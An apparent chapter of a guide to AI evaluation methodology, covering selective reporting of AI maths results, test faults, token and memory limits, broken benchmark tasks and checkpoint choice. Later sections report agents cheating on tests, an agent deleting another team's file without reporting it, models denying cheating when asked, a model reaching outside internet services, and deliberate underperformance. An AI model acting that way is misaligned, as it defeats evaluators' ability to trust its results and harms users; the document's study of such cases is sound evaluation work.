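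Because the team made only one full run, it could not have picked this success from a large number of failures. The result is therefore good evidence against a success rate of 1%, but it can't distinguish 40% from 95%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off success may say little about a typical attempt. They also concede that:

- others may be unable to reproduce such a test exactly, especially when it involves the internet, which changes over time;
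- a few runs can't rank models, because the same model's results may vary more than the results of different models;
- judging the outcome takes experts, and even a careful reading of the logs can miss things;
- human help makes it harder to say what the system achieved by itself.

One recommendation is to also report the success rate for a given budget, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, when testers have the resources to measure it.

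### Why cheap checking matters

A rare success is worth more to someone who can discard the failures. A company can test hundreds of programs and keep one, whereas every throw counts in a darts match, so a few bullseyes won't win it. How much more the success is worth depends on how much work it takes to find the attempt that succeeded.

If each run costs r, checking its result costs c, and a share p of runs succeeds, the average cost of obtaining one confirmed success is

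(r + c) / p.

Suppose a run costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds. If a computer can check each result for one cent, a confirmed success costs $1,010 on average. If an expert has to check each result at $200 apiece, a confirmed success costs $201,000. The model is equally good in both cases, but it is likely to be useful only in the first.

The check also has to be accurate. If it wrongly passed 1% of the failures, about ten false successes would get through for every real one.

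FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, relied on quick automatic checks. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a language model with an automatic evaluator in an evolutionary search. The model proposed programs, the evaluator scored them, and the search built on the best. One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three points lie on a line. (Lines may wrap around the grid's edges.) Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check a set by going through its pairs and looking for the third point. A set of 500 points has about 125,000 pairs, which a computer can check very quickly. FunSearch found larger cap sets than any known before, and no mathematician had to read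 the programs that failed.

Proofs written in ordinary language take much more work to check. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research. According to The Sociable, the team found that publicly available AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also tried the problems with an internal model. Its *First Proof submissions* estimates, based on expert feedback, that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. A success on First Proof is at least easy to interpret, because readers know that there were ten problems and that OpenAI did not choose them.

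Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This made it practical for AI companies to attempt many open problems, and also easy to leave out the number of failures when reporting results.

### Discoveries and missing denominators

A proof is correct regardless of how many failed attempts came before it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Mathematicians can check that proof without knowing how often Claude failed, but to judge whether Claude is likely to solve another problem, they need to know how many problems or runs the successes came from.

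In its 2026 study of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Google DeepMind reported how many it had tried. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened 700 conjectures that an online database of these problems labelled open, and human experts then evaluated the results. They counted 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new and the work of the AI alone, while the other eight were already in the literature. Liu puts the number of open problems solved at four.

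The system's success rate at proving open conjectures is better put at about 0.7% (five out of at most 692) than at 1.9% (13 out of 700). *From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 combine new proofs with finds in the literature, and that "open" was only the database's label. At least eight of the labels were out of date. Even the lower rate is little evidence of how well the system does on problems that mathematicians have worked on for years. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned, according to The Decoder, that many Erdős problems have never received systematic attention, so a 50-year-old problem may have had little work done on it.

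OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results" by an unreleased model called Astra, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted the same day that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Solving ten problems out of ten would suggest a very different model from solving ten out of a thousand.

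In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but the figure could also be for all ten together. Either way, it covers the successes and leaves out any failures.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of the same name (AGMAI), whose nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

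AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, it recommends that they publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

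OpenAI's next release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 families of related results. This time OpenAI also gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average.

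Neither 9% (372 out of 4,000) nor 18% (722 out of 4,000) is a success rate, because a family may cover several problems and one problem may produce several manuscripts. Liu also reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking system that Liu helped develop found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it was tested on, though a mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many of the attempted problems have a correct solution. To apply that rate to other problems, we would also need to know how OpenAI chose the 4,000.

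Repeating a demonstration is another way to find out how much it shows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing this took. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) reports eight runs of a publicly available model on the same problem, without web access. The model came out nearly a month before OpenAI published its disproof, so it could not have learned the answer in training. All eight runs produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using about 107,000 reasoning tokens on average.

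If the system succeeded only half the time, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 1 in 256. Huang's result is therefore strong evidence that the system can solve this problem reliably, which OpenAI's single success could not establish. It is much weaker evidence about other open problems, because AI was already known to be capable of solving this one.

### What to publish with a demonstration

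Anyone presenting a success as evidence of what a system can do should publish five things with it:

- The number of attempts, both at this task and at comparable ones. This includes attempts with earlier prompts or versions of the model, since those were also chances to succeed.
- How the task was chosen, and whether that happened before or after the results were known.
- All human help, including hints. Telling a model that a conjecture is false saves it from trying to prove it.
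- The cost of all the attempts, with waiting time and other incidental expenses listed separately.
- The check, and what it could have missed. Apple's review did not catch the broken sound switch, and a Lean proof can be correct without being new.

For the seller's working program, this might read: "The released model completed this task in 3 of 20 valid runs. We chose the task from a set of 20 after seeing the results. The model never succeeded on 13 of the 20 tasks. Nobody helped it during the runs. All 400 valid runs cost $600 in total, and automated tests checked the programs." (The cost and the tests are also invented.) A customer with similar tests could work out that completing a task like this takes six or seven runs on average and costs about $10. A customer who would have to check each program by hand might decide not to buy.

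## Failures that come from the test and not the model

Automated tests can reject correct programs or pass programs that don't work, so an evaluator has to check for both errors. The invented model failed all 20 valid runs on each of 13 tasks, and a customer who learns this will probably conclude that it can't do them. If the tests for one of those tasks reject correct programs, however, the model may have done that task 20 times.

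### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may produce a garbled sentence and still know the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a comparison can fail to do so when people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks but the model gets only the question.

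*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a study in which people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. The experimenters had given the people context that the models lacked, so the result doesn't show that people were better at the grammar.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways to test grammar, word prediction, analogies and reflective reasoning. For grammar, a tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect version. The first method also requires the model to understand the question and answer it. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. When a small model fails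 a test, the failure may therefore partly reflect the demands of the test rather than missing knowledge.

The distinction also applies to successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy doesn't establish competence if a shallow rule of thumb could produce the same answers.

Nobody can observe competence directly, however. Anyone who says that a failure hides a competence needs evidence that something else caused the failure.

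### Seven causes of a failed run

The log of a run often shows why it failed. Wording matters too, but that is a question of which prompts to sample.

| Cause | What the evaluator finds | How to count the run |
|---|---|---|
| Output cut off at a limit | The answer stops partway | Broken if users will have more room, otherwise a failure |
| Tool or server fault | A crash or timeout that the model did not cause | Broken |
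| Unreadable answer format | An answer that the grader could not extract | Regrade it if the prompt left the format open, otherwise a failure |
| Refusal | The model declines the task | A failure for the user, but no evidence about skill |
| Faulty task | Correct solutions fail, or none exists | Repair or remove the task for all runs, including successes |
| Wrong grader | A closer check contradicts the grade | Correct the grade |
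| Real error by the model | A fair attempt with a wrong result | A failure |

A failed run can have more than one cause. For example, a model may repeat itself without making progress until it reaches a time limit that would have been long enough for a better attempt. A run that reaches its time limit can also still pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 50 minutes per task and graded whatever they had written by then. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time in 78 runs, and 65 of them passed.

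A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to classify, because its failures can look like ordinary errors.

### Answers cut off at a token limit

The same token limit can cut off some models' answers much more often than others'. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 maths problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen maths outputs stopped before giving an answer, compared with 5 of the 300 from DeepSeek. None of the science answers were cut off.

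An automatic grader marked 373 of the Qwen maths outputs and 225 of the DeepSeek ones correct. How far apart the two groups are depends on what we do with the cut-off outputs:

| Treatment of cut-off outputs | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| Set aside | 93.0% | 76.3% |
| Count as successes | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Qwen's lead is about 8 percentage points in the first row and about 17 in the others.

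Yang and Hou also ran the DeepSeek models on the same problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All five outputs that had been too long now reached an answer, and three of the answers were right. It would therefore have been wrong to count all five as failures or all five as successes, but five outputs are too few to conclude much more.

### Memory and servers

The settings of the computer a coding agent works on also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated these amounts as strict limits and stopped any run that exceeded them, even for a moment. The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict limits to no limits.

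Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. The intermediate settings suggest that fewer crashes do not explain this rise, and that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Tripling the resources cut the errors to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain.

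As resources increased beyond three times the baseline, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they write any code. Other models choose a solution that needs less memory. A crash on this task is therefore partly due to the model's approach, and whether to blame the limit depends on how much memory users will have.

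The effect varies between tests. On SWE-bench, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the task. But one of the models, Inkling, scored 84.1% in one harness and 91.6% in another, and the gap for Devstral-2 in the earlier study was almost 29 points. No standard adjustment can correct a score for infrastructure, so testers have to measure the effect on their own system.

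### Bounds for the 200 cut-off runs

In the invented batch, the faulty limit cut off 200 of the released model's 600 runs. If there are s successes in v valid runs, and the test broke another b runs, the success rate without the fault would have been between

s / (v + b) and (s + b) / (v + b).

The lower bound assumes that every broken run would have failed, and the upper bound that every one would have succeeded. Here they are 60/600, or 10%, and 260/600, or 43.3%. Setting the broken runs aside gives 60/400, or 15%, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the valid ones. (These bounds cover only the missing results, and the statistical margin is extra.)

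Whether 15% is a fair estimate depends on which runs the fault affected. If one server had the wrong setting and handled ten runs of every task, the fault had nothing to do with what the model wrote, and 15% is fair. But suppose all 600 runs had the same limit, and it stopped only the long ones. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run of the same model in the same harness. If these runs follow that pattern, the limit would remove mostly runs that were going to fail, and 15% would be too high. On a task where every correct solution is long, the limit would remove successes instead.

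Hard tasks can also distort the figure by producing longer outputs. For example, a model might solve an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with 100 runs of each. If an output limit cuts off 10 easy runs and 60 hard ones, regardless of whether they would have succeeded, the remaining 130 runs contain about 76 successes, or 58%, although the average success rate on the two tasks is 45%. Calculating each task's rate before averaging gives the correct 45%. This method doesn't help if the long runs within a task are the ones that fail, or if no run of a task finishes.

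It is best to correct the limit and repeat all 200 runs, because repeating only the failures would favour the model. In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues repeated runs that hit the time limit or crashed, but only if they had not already passed. They applied this rule to every model, but that is only partly fair because a slow model gets more repeats. If 100 runs reach the limit, 50 pass anyway, and half of the 50 repeats pass, the count rises from 50 to 75 without any improvement in the model.

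### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported failures that critics blamed on the test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. Two of them became the centre of the dispute:

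- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

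Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 runs per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Success rates fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and on the Tower of Hanoi this happened even when the prompt included the solution method. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models as failing impossible puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the token limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy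 in a few trials.

The argument about River Crossing is correct, but the one about the token limit doesn't explain the main result, because most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen's first version put the limit at about seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at each step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model did write that it would stop to keep the answer short.

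In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the first wrong move typically came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move near the beginning. On River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs up, even though the three-pair solution has only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer the point about the program by saying that the standard solutions are probably in the training data, so letting a model use code would provide little evidence about its reasoning.

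Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They let the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

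The failures on impossible puzzles therefore came from the test. Those at eight disks came mainly from the model, but it is less clear that they were failures of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds the same collapse on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks, and attributes it to small random errors that add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete seven disks in 28% of runs, eight in 8% and nine in fewer than 1%, so the steep fall could happen even if the model never stops understanding the puzzle.

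Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the failures, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy still collapsed, and it did slightly worse than with random sampling. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without it. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write down both its move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

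All these results concern models from 2025 and earlier. Small errors are still the model's errors, and someone who needs 255 correct moves in a row gets a failed run. But the errors support the conclusion that these models could not carry out long procedures reliably without tools, which is a narrower claim than that they can't reason.

### Tasks that reject correct work

Impossible puzzles are easy to recognize once somebody does the math, but faulty programming tasks are harder to find because their tests usually come from the original software project and check details that aren't in the task description.

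To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three people check each of 1,699 tasks for problems, including tests that might reject valid solutions, and kept 500. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI later reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and that the tests rejected correct work in at least 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or about one in six of the whole benchmark, despite the earlier checks.

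OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement or find the original solution online.

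Dan and colleagues describe a task in this benchmark where the program had to list the applications installed on a computer. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported "Sample.app". This was a reasonable reading of the instructions, but the test required "Sample", so every run failed. Once the instructions specified removing ".app", all five systems solved the task. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though many of the repairs affected only the grading software. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution wrote a program from the new text, and that program had to pass the test.

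Declaring a task faulty takes more than suspicion. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that in one study of AI auditors, counting every flag on a defective task as a detection overstated the share of known defects found by as much as 54 percentage points. This was presumably because the auditors often flagged the right task for the wrong reason. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an auditor who claims that tests reject correct work has to write a program that follows the task description and run it to show that it fails. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection, were faulty, and two independent AI auditors agreed on 963 of them.

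### False successes

The o3 audit began with tasks the model had trouble solving, so it was bound to find mostly errors that had lowered the score. Errors that raise scores are common too. *CodeAssay* (2026), a programming benchmark, found 28 tasks with tests that required unstated behaviour and 59 with tests that passed a program known to be wrong.

In the invented batch, suppose one of the 13 tasks with no successes has tests that no program could pass. Removing that task raises the success rate from 15% to 15.8% (60 of 380). Suppose instead that one of the three best tasks has tests that pass any program. Removing that task lowers the rate to 11.6% (44 of 380). A team that investigates only failures will find the first fault but miss the second.

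Grading errors need the same care. Yang and Hou had three AI judges review 164 maths answers that the automatic grader had not accepted, and all three judged 118 of them correct. Counting those answers as correct moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead at the lower token limit. But the judges reviewed 70 answers from DeepSeek and only 24 from Qwen, and apart from a set of control questions, they saw no answers that the grader had accepted, so Yang and Hou don't claim that DeepSeek is better.

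Models can also produce false successes by cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A grader that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

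An evaluator can't subtract these percentages from a success rate on another test, because the scenarios are different and a run in which the model cheats may fail anyway. A high cheating rate also doesn't show that a model lacks skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks when Dan and colleagues blocked internet access and graded its code on a clean copy of the system. The rates do show that how much checking a result needs depends heavily on the model.

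Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A fault in the test can lead to cheating as well as failure. In one run the Chinese report describes, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to complete it until it contacted outside internet services.

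When a model passes a task by cheating, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the task itself. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, examined the successes of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the existing solution. Counting all of those as failures would have lowered its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor blocked access to the solutions and ran the test again, the model scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

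Runs with cheating therefore need to be repeated with the fault repaired or reported with bounds, just like cut-off runs. If the invented model had copied its answer in six of its 60 successes, the rate for the valid runs would fall from 15% to 13.5%, and the lower bound for all 600 runs would fall from 10% to 9%. The upper bound would stay at 43.3%, because the model might have solved those six without copying.

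### The objection that any failure can be excused

A sceptic may say that this approach can be used to defend any claim about a model. Competence can't be observed directly, so a defender can always blame a failure on some obstacle, and find another explanation if that one fails. Lawsen's reply to the Apple researchers shows how this can happen. When the token limit turned out to be too high to explain the failures, the explanation became that the models had chosen to stop.

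If an obstacle in the test caused the failures, the success rate should rise when the tester removes it. Gemini solved River Crossing puzzles once the puzzles were solvable, which supports blaming the test. But it still failed the Tower of Hanoi when it could answer in short steps, and Claude barely improved on Terminal-Bench with three times the resources.

Some changes that remove the obstacle also change the task. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a different task from listing its moves, and an agent with unlimited memory can use methods that an agent with limited memory cannot. Success after such a change supports only a claim about the new task.

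Testers often can't repeat every run, so they also need a rule for exclusions, written before they see any grades. For the invented batch, the rule could be "A run is broken if the harness stops it before it reaches the limit that customers will have." The rule has to apply to successes too, so a tester who discards failed runs from a faulty server also has to discard the runs that passed on it. The team should then report both 15% and 10%, so a reader who rejects the exclusions can use the lower figure.

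No rule can cover every fault. A tester who discovers a new fault partway through testing should change the rule, apply it to all the stored runs and publish the results under both versions. Similarly, after its audit, *CodeAssay* graded the same stored programs with the old tests and the new ones, so any difference in the grades came from the tests alone.

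## Unfinished checkpoints and the choice of model version

An early checkpoint produced 400 of the runs in the invented batch, and only four succeeded. The checkpoint had the same tasks, tools and limits as the released model had in its valid runs, so the test did not cause these failures. Whether we can infer anything about the released model from the 396 failures depends on what changed between the two versions.

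### What changes on the way to release

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then use example answers and rewards for good results to turn the base model into an assistant, a step called post-training. The product users get also includes software around the model, such as filters and tools.

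| Version | What is new | What a failed run may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Part of pretraining | Skills that the model has yet to learn |
| Base model | The rest of pretraining | Missing skill, or trouble following the instructions |
| Post-trained model | Following instructions, reasoning at length, refusing some requests | Missing skill, or a refusal |
| Released product | Filters, tools, effort settings, sometimes a second model | Any of these, or the added software |

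All four versions may have the same name, because developers name models as products and don't choose a new name every time the parameters change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, used one name for two models in August 2026, when it put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the previous one in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes them as "July" and "August".

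A model's results can change considerably between updates even if its name stays the same. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts about gore, 60.4% of responses were acceptable for the launch version, 79.7% after the May update and 82.7% after the June update. On prompts about hate, the share fell from 100% to 96.5% in June.

A single product can also contain two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks where Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The testers compared Fable with other models twice, once on the tasks Fable completed alone and once on those where Opus helped.

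### Which versions testers received in 2026

Outside testers sometimes get the final checkpoint before release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and also had access to a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual refusals. METR published its results in June, so they don't cover the version that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August.

METR knew which checkpoint it was testing but still could not get a reliable score. It tried to estimate how long a software task can be, in human working time, before the model's success rate drops to 50%. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

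Anthropic tests several snapshots, its word for checkpoints, while training a model. It bases its decision about the model's risk on the release candidate and the trend across the snapshots before it. The scores in the system card come from the final snapshot unless the card states otherwise.

The card is less clear about which snapshot produced the results on biological and chemical risks. Its summary attributes all the evaluations to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But the description of methods says the model often refused such tasks, so several scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which has no safeguards. The card doesn't specify which snapshot scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

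OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the higher of two versions' scores on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein. The release model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, so the results table shows 0.40. Using the higher score is reasonable when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability. Both scores were well below OpenAI's warning level of 0.60. For other tests, the nonprofit SecureBio received pre-release checkpoints, and the card states which kind of checkpoint produced each score.

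Two model cards can give different scores for the same model name and both be correct, because the name can refer to different snapshots. OpenAI warns in its card for the GPT-5.6 preview that the comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores it published earlier. Developers could make these changes easier to follow by giving every tested checkpoint a permanent label and stating which label each product uses.

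### An immature model or a different one

An early checkpoint can develop into several different models, whereas a turtle hatchling is already a turtle and can only grow into an adult one. For example, a developer can copy the checkpoint, train one copy to write software and another to hold conversations, and release both.

We can treat an unfinished checkpoint as an immature version of the released model for a given task if it already does the task in roughly the same way. Its failures then show how far the ability had developed. If the checkpoint lacks something the released model relies on, we can learn almost nothing about the released model from its failures. Which case applies may differ from task to task.

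Claude Mythos Preview looks like an immature version on one task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. The earlier checkpoint could already do the whole attack, and the newer one apparently did it more often. (With so few attempts, two equally good checkpoints with a success rate near 50% would differ by at least this much about 26% of the time.)

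The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one had never completed it, so someone who read only the April result would have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could not do it. That conclusion would have been out of date for some users, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint.

The clearest case of a different model comes from early in pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, examined 34 models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), every one of these models with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The change came from induction heads, parts of the model that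 find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured a similar change in the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The test gave a model the same random sequence twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the advantage was 0.022 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). At the next checkpoint tested, it was 9.7 nats, which means the right token was roughly 16,000 times more probable the second time. A tester could run the earlier checkpoint thousands of times without learning how well the later one copies.

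For the hypothetical early checkpoint, a 1% success rate fits either description. The team would have to read its run logs or test later checkpoints to find out which is right.

### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also vary between checkpoints saved shortly after one another. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose overall but fluctuated in every category of task except translation. Answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training.

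To measure this, they averaged the size of the change from each checkpoint to the next. For m checkpoints with scores L₁ to L_m, the formula is

(|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |L_m − L_{m−1}|) / (m − 1).

Larger models were not consistently steadier by this measure. The 13-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% over the last fifth of its training, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points.

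In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They also trained 20 such models, changing only the random starting parameters or the order of the data. On benchmarks where scores fluctuated more between the final checkpoints, scores also tended to vary more between these training runs. Testing the last few checkpoints is therefore a way to estimate how much a result depends on chance in training, and it takes less compute than training more models.

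A single checkpoint can even lead to the wrong conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models learn grammar better if they first train on artificial sequences of brackets. In one comparison, the method led by 2.93 points after 10,000 training steps. But it was behind by an average of 0.28 points across six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000, and it led at only two of them.

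Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Measured on the average of 30 benchmarks, their predictions were right in 68.9% of cases when they used only final checkpoints, and in 71.3% when they averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints for both sizes of model. On 20 of the 30 benchmarks, similar averaging reduced the error in predicting a large model's score.

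Another method averages the parameters of several checkpoints and tests the merged model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Nishida and colleagues found that merging raised the overall score from 47.7% to as much as 48.3% and made it steadier. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely scores followed the order of training, where 1 means every later checkpoint scored higher and 0 means no relation. Merging four checkpoints raised this measure on 13 of 14 benchmarks, including the reading test RACE, where it rose from 0.237 to 0.745. The exception was the general knowledge test MMLU, where it fell from 0.248 to 0.200.

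Wang and colleagues explain the gain by treating each checkpoint as an ideal model plus random noise. If the noise is independent, averaging N checkpoints divides its variance by N. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all their training, so the real reduction is probably smaller. Merging could also hide a real decline, so a smoother curve is not always more accurate. The merged model is a new model, so its score describes the released model only if the developer releases the merged version.

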